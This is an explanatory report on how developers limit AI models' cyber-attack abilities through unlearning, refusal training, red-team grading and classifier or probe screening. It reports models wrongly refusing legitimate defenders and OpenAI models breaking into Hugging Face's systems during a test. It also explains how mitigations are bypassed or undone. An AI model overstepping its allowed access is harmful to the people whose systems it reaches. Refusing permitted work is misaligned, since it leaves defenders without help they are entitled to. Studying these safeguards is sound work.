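Tests that require the model to build an exploit come closer to measuring what an attacker would gain. ExploitBench, for example, uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and divides progress into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic found that every model tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 got any further inside the sandbox, a barrier that limits what a compromised engine can do. A model that forgot facts about browser flaws might still get as far as before, or it might stop at the first step.

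Even exploit tests cover only part of an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor and the stronger Mythos 5. The testers switched off the models' usual mitigations.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: open-source targets where the model at least caused a memory-safety crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
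| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took control of the program's execution | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 is clearly behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits, but AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and found the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks. Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in 8 of 10 attempts. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so getting through them depends less on writing new exploits. Removing only a model's ability to write exploits could therefore leave much of its ability to help with network attacks.

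An adequate test of unlearning would run the model on exploit tasks and network ranges before and after the removal, with tools and several attempts. It would also check that the model could still find and repair flaws. No published study seems to have done this. The RMU variants from 2025 and 2026 are still scored on WMDP and MMLU, or on similar questions, and these scores don't measure uplift.

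### Making the removal last

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that unlearning suppresses harmful abilities in most situations, but that further training has often restored them. The researchers call the durability of unlearning an open problem and warn that fragile removal can make developers overconfident when they decide whether to release a model.

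RMU's design may help explain the fragility. It updates the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, so it takes little compute to run on large models. Because the rest of the network is unchanged, further training may only need to repair those three layers. The probe results don't rule this out, because they show what can be read from the activations, and knowledge can remain in weights that the disturbed activations no longer engage properly.

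Li and colleagues did not address retraining of open-weight models. Retraining is a smaller problem for closed models. Some developers let customers fine-tune these models through an interface, but the developer can apply unlearning afterwards, before the customer uses the fine-tuned model.

To make the removal last, a developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model so that the simulated fine-tuning achieves less. This works best against the kinds of retraining the developer simulated, but an attacker can use another kind or train for longer. In the biology experiments of *Deep Ignorance*, about 1,000 steps of retraining were enough to undo methods applied after the main training, far fewer than it took to undo data filtering.

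Developers can also decide before pretraining where in the network a skill will go, as Roland and colleagues did with their removable modules. In ordinary training, every example can change any weight. To confine a skill, the developer lets the examples that teach it change only a reserved set of weights, and can delete that set later.

*Beyond Data Filtering* used the same principle to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after RMU, probably because most of it never entered the remaining weights, whereas RMU has to disrupt knowledge already spread through the network.

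A developer can't confine a skill to reserved weights in a model that is already trained. The experiments so far measured how well small models predict or recall text on a subject, so it is still unknown whether deleting the reserved weights would stop a large model from writing exploits.

### Claude Opus 4.7

The clearest case of a developer trying to weaken a commercial model's cyber ability is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026. Anthropic had just limited the release of Mythos Preview and wanted to test new cyber mitigations on a less capable model first. In the announcement of Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented" with efforts to reduce the model's cyber ability during training, but it did not explain its methods or report how much they reduced that ability, if at all.

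The announcement includes results on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, Opus 4.6 73.8% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. Opus 4.7 scored practically the same as its predecessor, even though Anthropic reported a notable improvement in advanced software engineering.

This would be expected if the weakening had cancelled out the gain in hacking ability that usually comes with better coding. Mythos Preview scored higher, so Opus 4.7 is unlikely to have reached the limit of the test. But the coding gains may have come in areas that matter little for reproducing flaws, in which case the score would have stayed level even without the weakening. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison like Moonshot's, with a version trained without the weakening, and Anthropic has not published one.

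CyberGym also measures only an early part of exploitation, reproducing a flaw, which is much easier than using the flaw to gain control. The model's ability to write exploits may have fallen more than the CyberGym score suggests, or not at all. The announcement has no figures on whether fine-tuning could restore any lost ability, or on how the weakening affected defenders.

Besides weakening Opus 4.7's cyber abilities, Anthropic released it with a system that detects and blocks high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals who needed the model for legitimate work to apply to its Cyber Verification Program. Such a programme can lift blocks for approved users, but it can't restore an ability that the model lost in training. To get round this problem, Li and colleagues proposed offering the unlearned model to the public and keeping the original for approved users, such as security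 professionals.

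## Training the model to refuse harmful requests

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them only in safe terms. It makes the model less likely to help with hacking but doesn't remove its ability to do so. In a September 2026 single-message test, the two best models gave usable help with fewer than 1% of harmful requests. Models do much worse when the harm emerges only over a long task, and they still refuse defenders whose requests look just like an attacker's.

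### From a written policy to trained behaviour

Training starts from a written policy on what the model may do. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that the policy's design matters because developers derive the training examples from it. The simplest policy bans whole topics, such as malware, but this blocks students and defenders who want to understand malware as well as criminals who want to use it.

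A policy can instead weigh what an answer offers each side. Anthropic took this approach for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which block ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems because such uses help attackers far more than defenders. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at Irregular, propose rating the technical content of each request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
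- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer demonstrates
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such a thing

The model can then treat requests about the same program differently. Checking the program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for security flaws contributes a little. Writing an exploit contributes the main technical work, and also running the exploit against other people's systems contributes nearly all the work. The developer decides at what point on the scales the model starts refusing. But the ratings depend on expert judgement, and the experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task needs.

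The developer then needs examples of good answers. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of the policy, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the policy, judges the answers and discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI trains its new model to imitate the remaining examples, but leaves the policy out of the request so that the model learns to recall and apply it unprompted.

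This supervised stage gives the model roughly the right behaviour, and reinforcement learning refines it. The model writes answers, another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In older refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused or complied.

### Rewarding safe answers

A model trained to choose between refusing and complying relies heavily on how a request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 for the same technical figures about igniting a firework material. The model refused the more suspiciously worded request and answered the other in full. Linder and colleagues observed the same problem in security, where three leading models refused or carried out identical actions depending on the request's opening words.

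OpenAI therefore introduced safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. This training judges the safety of the answer rather than the apparent intent of the user. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without usable detail, or decline and suggest an alternative. During reinforcement learning, each answer earns the reward

r = h × s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. With invented scores, four possible answers to a request for an exploit might compare as follows:

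| Answer | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete working exploit | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial code with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| An explanation of the flaw and how to repair it | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

OpenAI multiplies the scores, so helpfulness cannot make up for a seriously unsafe answer. If it added them, the working exploit would earn 1.0, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1. Intent still matters in one case, when a user openly states a wish to do harm. The policy then requires the model to refuse even information it could otherwise give.

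OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training by training two versions of a model that differed only in this respect and testing them on about 9,000 real ChatGPT prompts on sensitive subjects. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

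The evidence for cyber is weaker. Yuan and colleagues grouped cyber requests with other illicit wrongdoing, and in that group the new version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests. The only area they studied separately was biology, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, although the two models also differ in many other ways. Leaving out detail reduces harm most when working out the detail is the hard part, but an expert attacker may need only a sentence on where a flaw is.

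*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give safe, informative answers, partly because training centred on refusals can be shallow and brittle.

### The ability remains

Developers can offer the same model with very different limits because the limits leave much of its ability in place. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions and is open only to vetted users. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions, without refusals, to measure what a model can do.

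OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts numbers on the difference. It compares ordinary access with Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders:

| Tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for testing defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

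The figures reflect all of OpenAI's mitigations together, so refusal training accounts for an unknown share of the gap. But they show that a user who gets past the mitigations has a very capable model.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was running them with reduced refusals of cyber requests, according to SANS, a security training organisation.

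Because a model's willingness to help is separate from its ability, a developer can also make the model refuse more requests from particular users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that rules out most dual-use security work, and applies it to accounts it considers higher risk.

### Scoring the request and the answer separately

To decide whether a model should have refused, a grader has to consider both what the user asked for and what the model provided. Scale AI, which sells red teaming (simulated attacks that test a model's defences), scores the two separately. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes this method.

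The first score, request posture, rates what the user asked for. Graders assign it before they read the answer, because the same request looks more malicious when the answer is dangerous than when it is harmless. The second score, capability uplift, rates how much closer the answer brought the user to causing harm. Graders judge this by how much work remains before an attack could happen. If the model only explains a technique, the user has to do all the programming and then choose a victim, whereas working code leaves only the choice of victim.

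Together, the scores determine whether a failure is rated P0 (critical), P1 (high) or P2 (medium). Suppose a model writes the same working scanner, a program that looks for security weaknesses, for two users. One asked for it to check their own code, and the other named a target. The uplift is the same because both users have equally little left to do, but Scale rates the first case as medium and the second as critical because the second request was more harmful. When a request names a victim, the model fails if it describes a method, even if it writes no code.

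Unlike uplift in the usual sense, Scale's capability uplift score doesn't subtract what the user could have done with other tools, so a working scanner scores the same whether or not an equally good one is free to download. Another weakness is in the request score, where graders disregard cover stories such as a claim to be a penetration tester (someone companies pay to attack their systems), but a user's statement that the code is their own is just as hard to verify.

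### Scale's test of six models

In September 2026, Scale tested six models on 1,849 single-message prompts written by people. The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to comply. An AI judge recorded a violation when an answer was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

| Models | Share of prompts with a violation | Approximate number |
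|---|---|---|
| The worst performer, an open-weight model | 44% | 814 |
| Every closed frontier model | under 16% | under 296 |
| The two best closed models | under 1% | under 19 |

With this many prompts, the standard error of the 44% figure is only about 1.2 percentage points, so chance can't explain such a wide gap. The cause is less certain, because classifiers may account for some of closed models' low rates. Scale also has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing.

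The AI judge is a larger source of doubt because it can assess whether code looks dangerous, but not whether it works. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as agents that write and run code, and having cyber experts assess what they build. The judge's mistakes matter most for the best models. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a hundred, that would produce about 18 violations, the most that either of the two best models could have had in total.

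Single-prompt tests also provide little evidence of how a model handles persistent attackers. If a model fails 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure could be much lower, but a test with one message per prompt can't measure it. OpenAI's tests of longer conversations come closer to measuring it because they count the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt.

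A low violation rate is also no proof of good judgement. A model that refused every request would score 0%.

### Refusals by coding agents

Much of the help that attackers now want comes from agents that work through many steps, and refusal tests have not kept up. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed 13 collections of malicious coding requests from 2023 to 2025. Ten contained only single messages, although earlier work had found that refusal rates over several messages could differ from single-message rates by up to 50 percentage points.

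Steinberg and Gal (2026) found in *MOSAIC-Bench* that nine commercial coding agents produced exploitable code in 53–86% of tasks split into stages, and refused only twice in all. When asked directly, four leading agents produced exploitable code in 0–20.4% of cases. A model may therefore do well on a test like Scale's and still rarely refuse harmful work spread over a long task.

Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated agent tasks to its training, modelled on real security-related use, to teach the model to act safely as well as answer safely. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as the company's other recent models, while still helping with dual-use and harmless security work. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests of all kinds somewhat more often than its predecessors.

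Stronger refusals can also stop more legitimate work. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, in tests of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Long tasks can also cause wrongful refusals. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) found none when models received a harmless task in one message, but over several messages Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly refused 2.7% of the time and o3 0.8%.

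### Refusing defenders

The most detailed study of wrongful refusals in security, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), also comes from Scale. It analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoided useful detail as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for the open-weight Llama 3.3.

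The models most often refused some of the work that defenders need most. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (close off its weak points) and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests to analyse logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. However, such words alone predicted refusals poorly. A measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them much better, which suggests that the models were reacting to a general resemblance to harmful requests.

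All three models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date. More recent results are mixed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refuses them on sensitive subjects. But ordinary users of Astra can complete only 2.4% of the exploit-writing tasks in OpenAI's test of defensive work, so defenders without special access get almost no help from the model in proving that a flaw is serious.

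Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July break-in. Its staff submitted the attacker's commands and code to leading commercial models, but the providers blocked the requests, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes Hugging Face's complaint that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The blocks may have come from classifiers rather than the models' own refusals, but either way the defenders did not get the help they requested. In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), chief executive Clem Delangue said it was dangerous to rely on closed US models during an attack.

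### Why a stated purpose proves little

Telling the models that a request was authorised seemed to backfire for defenders in the competition data. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed the mention of authorisation from the refused requests, the 21.8% rate fell to 13.7%. Because they rewrote only requests that the models had already refused, the rate could hardly have risen, and chance may explain part of the drop. Still, the models may have learned to associate claims of authorisation with deception.

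Newer models may instead be too permissive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

Neither tendency solves the problem, because an attacker can type the same words as a defender. How much a claim should change the model's estimate depends on how often each group makes it:

odds of an attacker after the claim = odds before × P(claim | attacker) / P(claim | legitimate user)

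Suppose again, with invented figures, that one request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that 60% of attackers but only 20% of legitimate users say they have permission. The claim then triples the odds that a user is an attacker, from 1:999 to 3:999, but about 997 in every 1,000 people who make it are still legitimate. If a model treats the claim as a reason to refuse, most of the people it turns away will be legitimate users. If it accepts the claim as permission, it will help every attacker who claims to have permission, and more attackers will learn to say so.

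Linder and colleagues conclude that refusals should depend on the technical content of a request instead of its stated purpose. This makes decisions more consistent, but a defender and an attacker who send the same request still get the same answer. To treat them differently, the developer needs evidence from outside the text, such as a verified identity or the account's past activity.

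## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

Classifiers are smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful requests and answers. They are separate from the main model, so a developer can retrain them or make them stricter without changing the model. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, stopped almost all undisguised attempts to write exploits. They also stop a lot of harmless security work.

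### One request through the pipeline

When a user asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for a known flaw, a probe scores the request from the model's internal activations as the model processes it. The probe takes little enough compute to run on all traffic. Most requests score low, and the model answers them as usual. If the score is high, a stronger classifier, itself a language model, evaluates the conversation. The system then combines the two results to decide whether to block, as Anthropic explains in the model's system card.

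Screening continues while the model works, which matters for agents because one instruction can start hours of activity. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where each attempt can last up to 300 turns. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 turns on average. The delay may arise because an attempt begins with reading code and running the program, as ordinary debugging does. The test measures how well the classifiers recognise openly offensive work, which is easier to detect than work an attacker has tried to disguise.

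The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A user can therefore trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, for instance by asking about a file that contains exploit code.

The effect of a block depends on how the person is using the model. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 normally takes over and the user sees a notice. If the user has turned off this hand-over, the conversation pauses. Software that calls the model directly receives a refusal unless its programmer has set up the hand-over.

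A drawback of the notice is that attackers also learn the system has detected something. For one other category, requests about developing AI models, Anthropic at first intervened without telling users. It reasoned that people can probe a visible block, so a visible block has to be more robust and takes longer to build. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company called its decision not to tell users "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible hand-overs.

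### Training a text classifier

Anthropic published its basic method in January 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues). The method starts from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model that does not refuse requests writes example requests and answers for each kind. To vary the examples, the researchers translate and rephrase them and add known types of jailbreak. They also mix in ordinary harmless text, then train one classifier on requests and another on answers. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples.

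The second classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer at the first token *t* for which

P(complete answer is harmful | tokens 1 to *t*) > τ

The developer chooses the threshold τ. A low threshold stops harmful answers sooner but also cuts off more harmless ones, because the decision is based on less evidence.

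In an automated test using jailbreaks absent from the classifiers' training data, the model refused 14% of attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers also increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. These results concern chemical weapons, where harmful requests are easier to separate from legitimate ones than in cyber.

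### Why developers use two checks

When attackers are rare, most flagged sessions are false alarms, and a second check can remove most of these. In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious. The first check detects 99% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The second check examines only the flagged sessions, detecting 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 2% of the harmless ones.

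| | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Flagged by both checks | 94 | 200 | 32% |

If the service blocked everything that the first check flagged, it would stop about 100 harmless sessions for each malicious one. The second check cuts that to about two. It runs on only 10,098 sessions, about 1% of the total, so the developer can use a much larger model for it. However, the second check wrongly clears five malicious sessions that the first check flagged, and it can't recover any that the first check missed.

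The example is optimistic about the second check's accuracy. The first check wrongly flagged all 9,999 harmless sessions that reach the second, so many of them are probably hard for any classifier to tell apart from malicious ones. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 2%, about 2,000 harmless sessions would be blocked, and fewer than one blocked session in twenty would be malicious. The second check therefore helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first.

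### Probes

A probe suits the first check because it does hardly any work of its own. The main model computes its activations anyway, and the simplest probe just takes a weighted sum of them:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations at the current token, w is a list of weights that the probe has learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

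A single odd word can produce a high score, so the researchers average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training. They also make the probe learn mainly from the tokens that look most harmful. Otherwise it would learn to give high scores to the harmless opening of any conversation that later becomes harmful.

Probes also make somewhat different mistakes from text classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on jailbreak attempts, the probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, although the second pair cost more. The final system gives them nearly equal influence:

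final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × text classifier score

Anthropic compared four designs, in the order in which it developed them:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first design | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
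| A probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Reading the answer together with the request roughly halved refusals, since some answers make sense only in light of the question. It also took more compute, which later designs reduced. Anthropic tried the last design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the system flagged about one in 110 of those cases, or 0.05% of all traffic.

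All four designs screened for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their refusal rates don't indicate how often cyber classifiers would refuse requests. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, even though the developers had set them all to the same refusal rate on general conversations. Specialists could therefore face more mistaken refusals than that rate suggests.

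### Google's probes for cyber misuse

The most detailed public figures on screening for cyber misuse come from Google DeepMind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the probes on several kinds of harmless and harmful requests, and compared them with Gemini models instructed to do the same job.

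| Type of request | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short harmful requests, missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Harmful requests in very long inputs, missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Harmful requests over several messages, missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
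| Harmful requests rewritten by an automated attacker, missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole input. This fails when a programmer submits an entire codebase, because a few telling words barely change the average over hundreds of thousands. If 10 consecutive tokens score +8 each and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.91, which looks harmless. The improved probe averages over stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest result, here +8. Training a probe directly on long inputs also works, but it took 22 times the resources.

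The improved probe made about as few errors overall as the Gemini models and cost over 10,000 times less to run. The best results came from a system that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the rest, about 8% of requests, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This system had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error overlap. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in the public versions of Gemini.

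These detection rates are much lower than the 99% in the invented example. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence, and the last row of the table supports this. They also screened only requests, and a system that reads the answer too has a second chance to detect misuse.

The improved probe's false positives matter to defenders because it wrongly flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. This is partly due to how the researchers chose the threshold. They gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question only 2. They reasoned that occasionally flagging harmless security questions is acceptable, while flagging ordinary users almost never is.

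Occasional false alarms add up for someone who works in security all day. If a system blocked every request the probe flagged, and each harmless security question had an independent 6.71% chance of a false alarm, a defender who asked 50 such questions would have a 97% chance of being blocked at least once. A second check would reduce this chance, but Flash is not an obvious choice for it, because it wrongly flagged harmless security questions twice as often as the probe did.

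### What Fable 5 blocks

Fable 5 was Anthropic's first attempt to offer the public a model with the hacking ability of its restricted Mythos line. The Hacker News (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model sold as two products that differ in their layer of classifiers. To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful exchanges, added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, and then kept adding attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

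Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Broad examples | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, hiding from security software, moving stolen data, attacking the internet's core systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, gaining administrator rights, testing industrial control systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known defenders |
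| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing fixes, analysing logs and malware, responding to incidents, education | Allow, apart from false positives |

Even prohibited use includes some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise hiding from security software and moving data out of a network. It blocks requests for help with these techniques anyway because the techniques appear so often in real attacks and can do so much harm.

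Anthropic aims to block flaw-finding only when it would give an attacker uplift beyond what other models provide, so what it blocks should change as competitors improve. This standard is hard for a classifier to apply because a request to check some code looks the same whether the code contains a simple flaw or one that only a top expert could find.

Anthropic handles this uncertainty with a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and most harmful ones score above 70 but a few score around 50. A threshold of 70 would miss those few, while a threshold of 40 would catch them but also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 70. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that lowers a harmful request's score from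 90 to 60 would still fail.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. After a reported bypass led to the model's suspension in June 2026, the company widened the blocks further by training a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

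### The hand-over to Opus 4.8

The hand-over makes a large margin more tolerable, because a user whose harmless request triggers a false alarm still gets an answer. It is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous work. With its mitigations off, Opus 4.8 wrote some working exploits in the Firefox test, so Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) overstates its limits in reporting that it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Opus 4.8 wrote only about a tenth as many exploits as Mythos 5, however, so the hand-over removes most of the successes in that test.

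Defenders may lose less from using the weaker model. Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% at reproducing known flaws on CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, so a company that wants to confirm a reported flaw would get almost as much help from Opus 4.8, provided that it doesn't refuse the request. Opus 4.8 also has its own classifiers, which block both prohibited and high-risk dual use by default, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. A request for an exploit can therefore be blocked on both models. Verified defenders can have the Opus 4.8 block lifted for dual-use work.

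At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers on Fable 5 intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive, because it includes correct blocks. It also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, so the cyber share is smaller. A 5% rate would mean 50,000 interventions per million sessions. If 100 of the million sessions were malicious, as in the earlier example, and the classifiers caught every one, only one intervention in 500 would stop an attacker.

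The figure is about a hundred times the 0.05% from the Sonnet 4.5 trial, but comparing them directly is misleading because the Sonnet figure counts individual requests, and a long session gives the classifiers many chances to intervene. If each request had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a session of 100 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. Fable 5's classifiers also cover more subjects with a larger margin, and the published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes to the gap.

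An average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or handed them over to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming benchmark, the hand-over rate was 100%, so someone whose daily work resembled that benchmark would hardly have used Fable 5 at all.

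### Later models and other developers

Anthropic relaxed some of the limits with Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The new version lets all users look for flaws in source code but still blocks them from looking for flaws in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which software usually reaches customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't. Whether a user has the source code therefore gives the classifier some evidence about who is asking, without relying on the user's word. This evidence is imperfect because attackers can read open-source code and defenders sometimes have to check software they bought.

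In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example and blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5's. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive work than Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model.

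Opus 5 has the same two-stage design as Fable 5 but hands requests to another model less often, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, pass requests for exploits, penetration testing and flaw-finding in compiled programs to Opus 4.8, but handle secure coding and source-code scanning themselves. Anthropic also uses unspecified "account trust signals" to reduce false positives, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. These signals provide evidence from outside the conversation, which a classifier that only reads text lacks.

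As of November 2026, the newest version, Fable 5.2, also hands offensive cyber requests to Opus 4.8, but it sends biology requests to the newer Opus 5. The likely reason is that Opus 5 is too good at hacking to be a safe replacement, since it wrote about six times as many exploits as Opus 4.8 in the Firefox test. If so, the gap between what defenders get and what the best model could do will widen with each release, unless Anthropic finds a stronger model that it considers safe to take these requests.

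Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence that cyber remains harder to screen. The company charges for requests that the classifiers block before the model has written anything if the subject is biology, copying the model's abilities or AI development. It says its false positive rates were lowest in these categories as of September 2026. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. The help page for the Fable models also says that people with routine security tasks should expect "high fallback rates".

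OpenAI and Google also run a check that needs little compute before one that needs more. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system from 2025 in which a fast first classifier detects only whether a conversation concerns biology, and a second then examines the conversations that do. Sorting by topic is simple and hard to get wrong, but in cyber it would send a lot of ordinary programming to the second check. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Astra don't separate the effect of classifiers from that of its other mitigations. Google's published work shows that it runs cyber probes on Gemini, but the error rates above come from test collections, and real traffic contains a different mix of requests.

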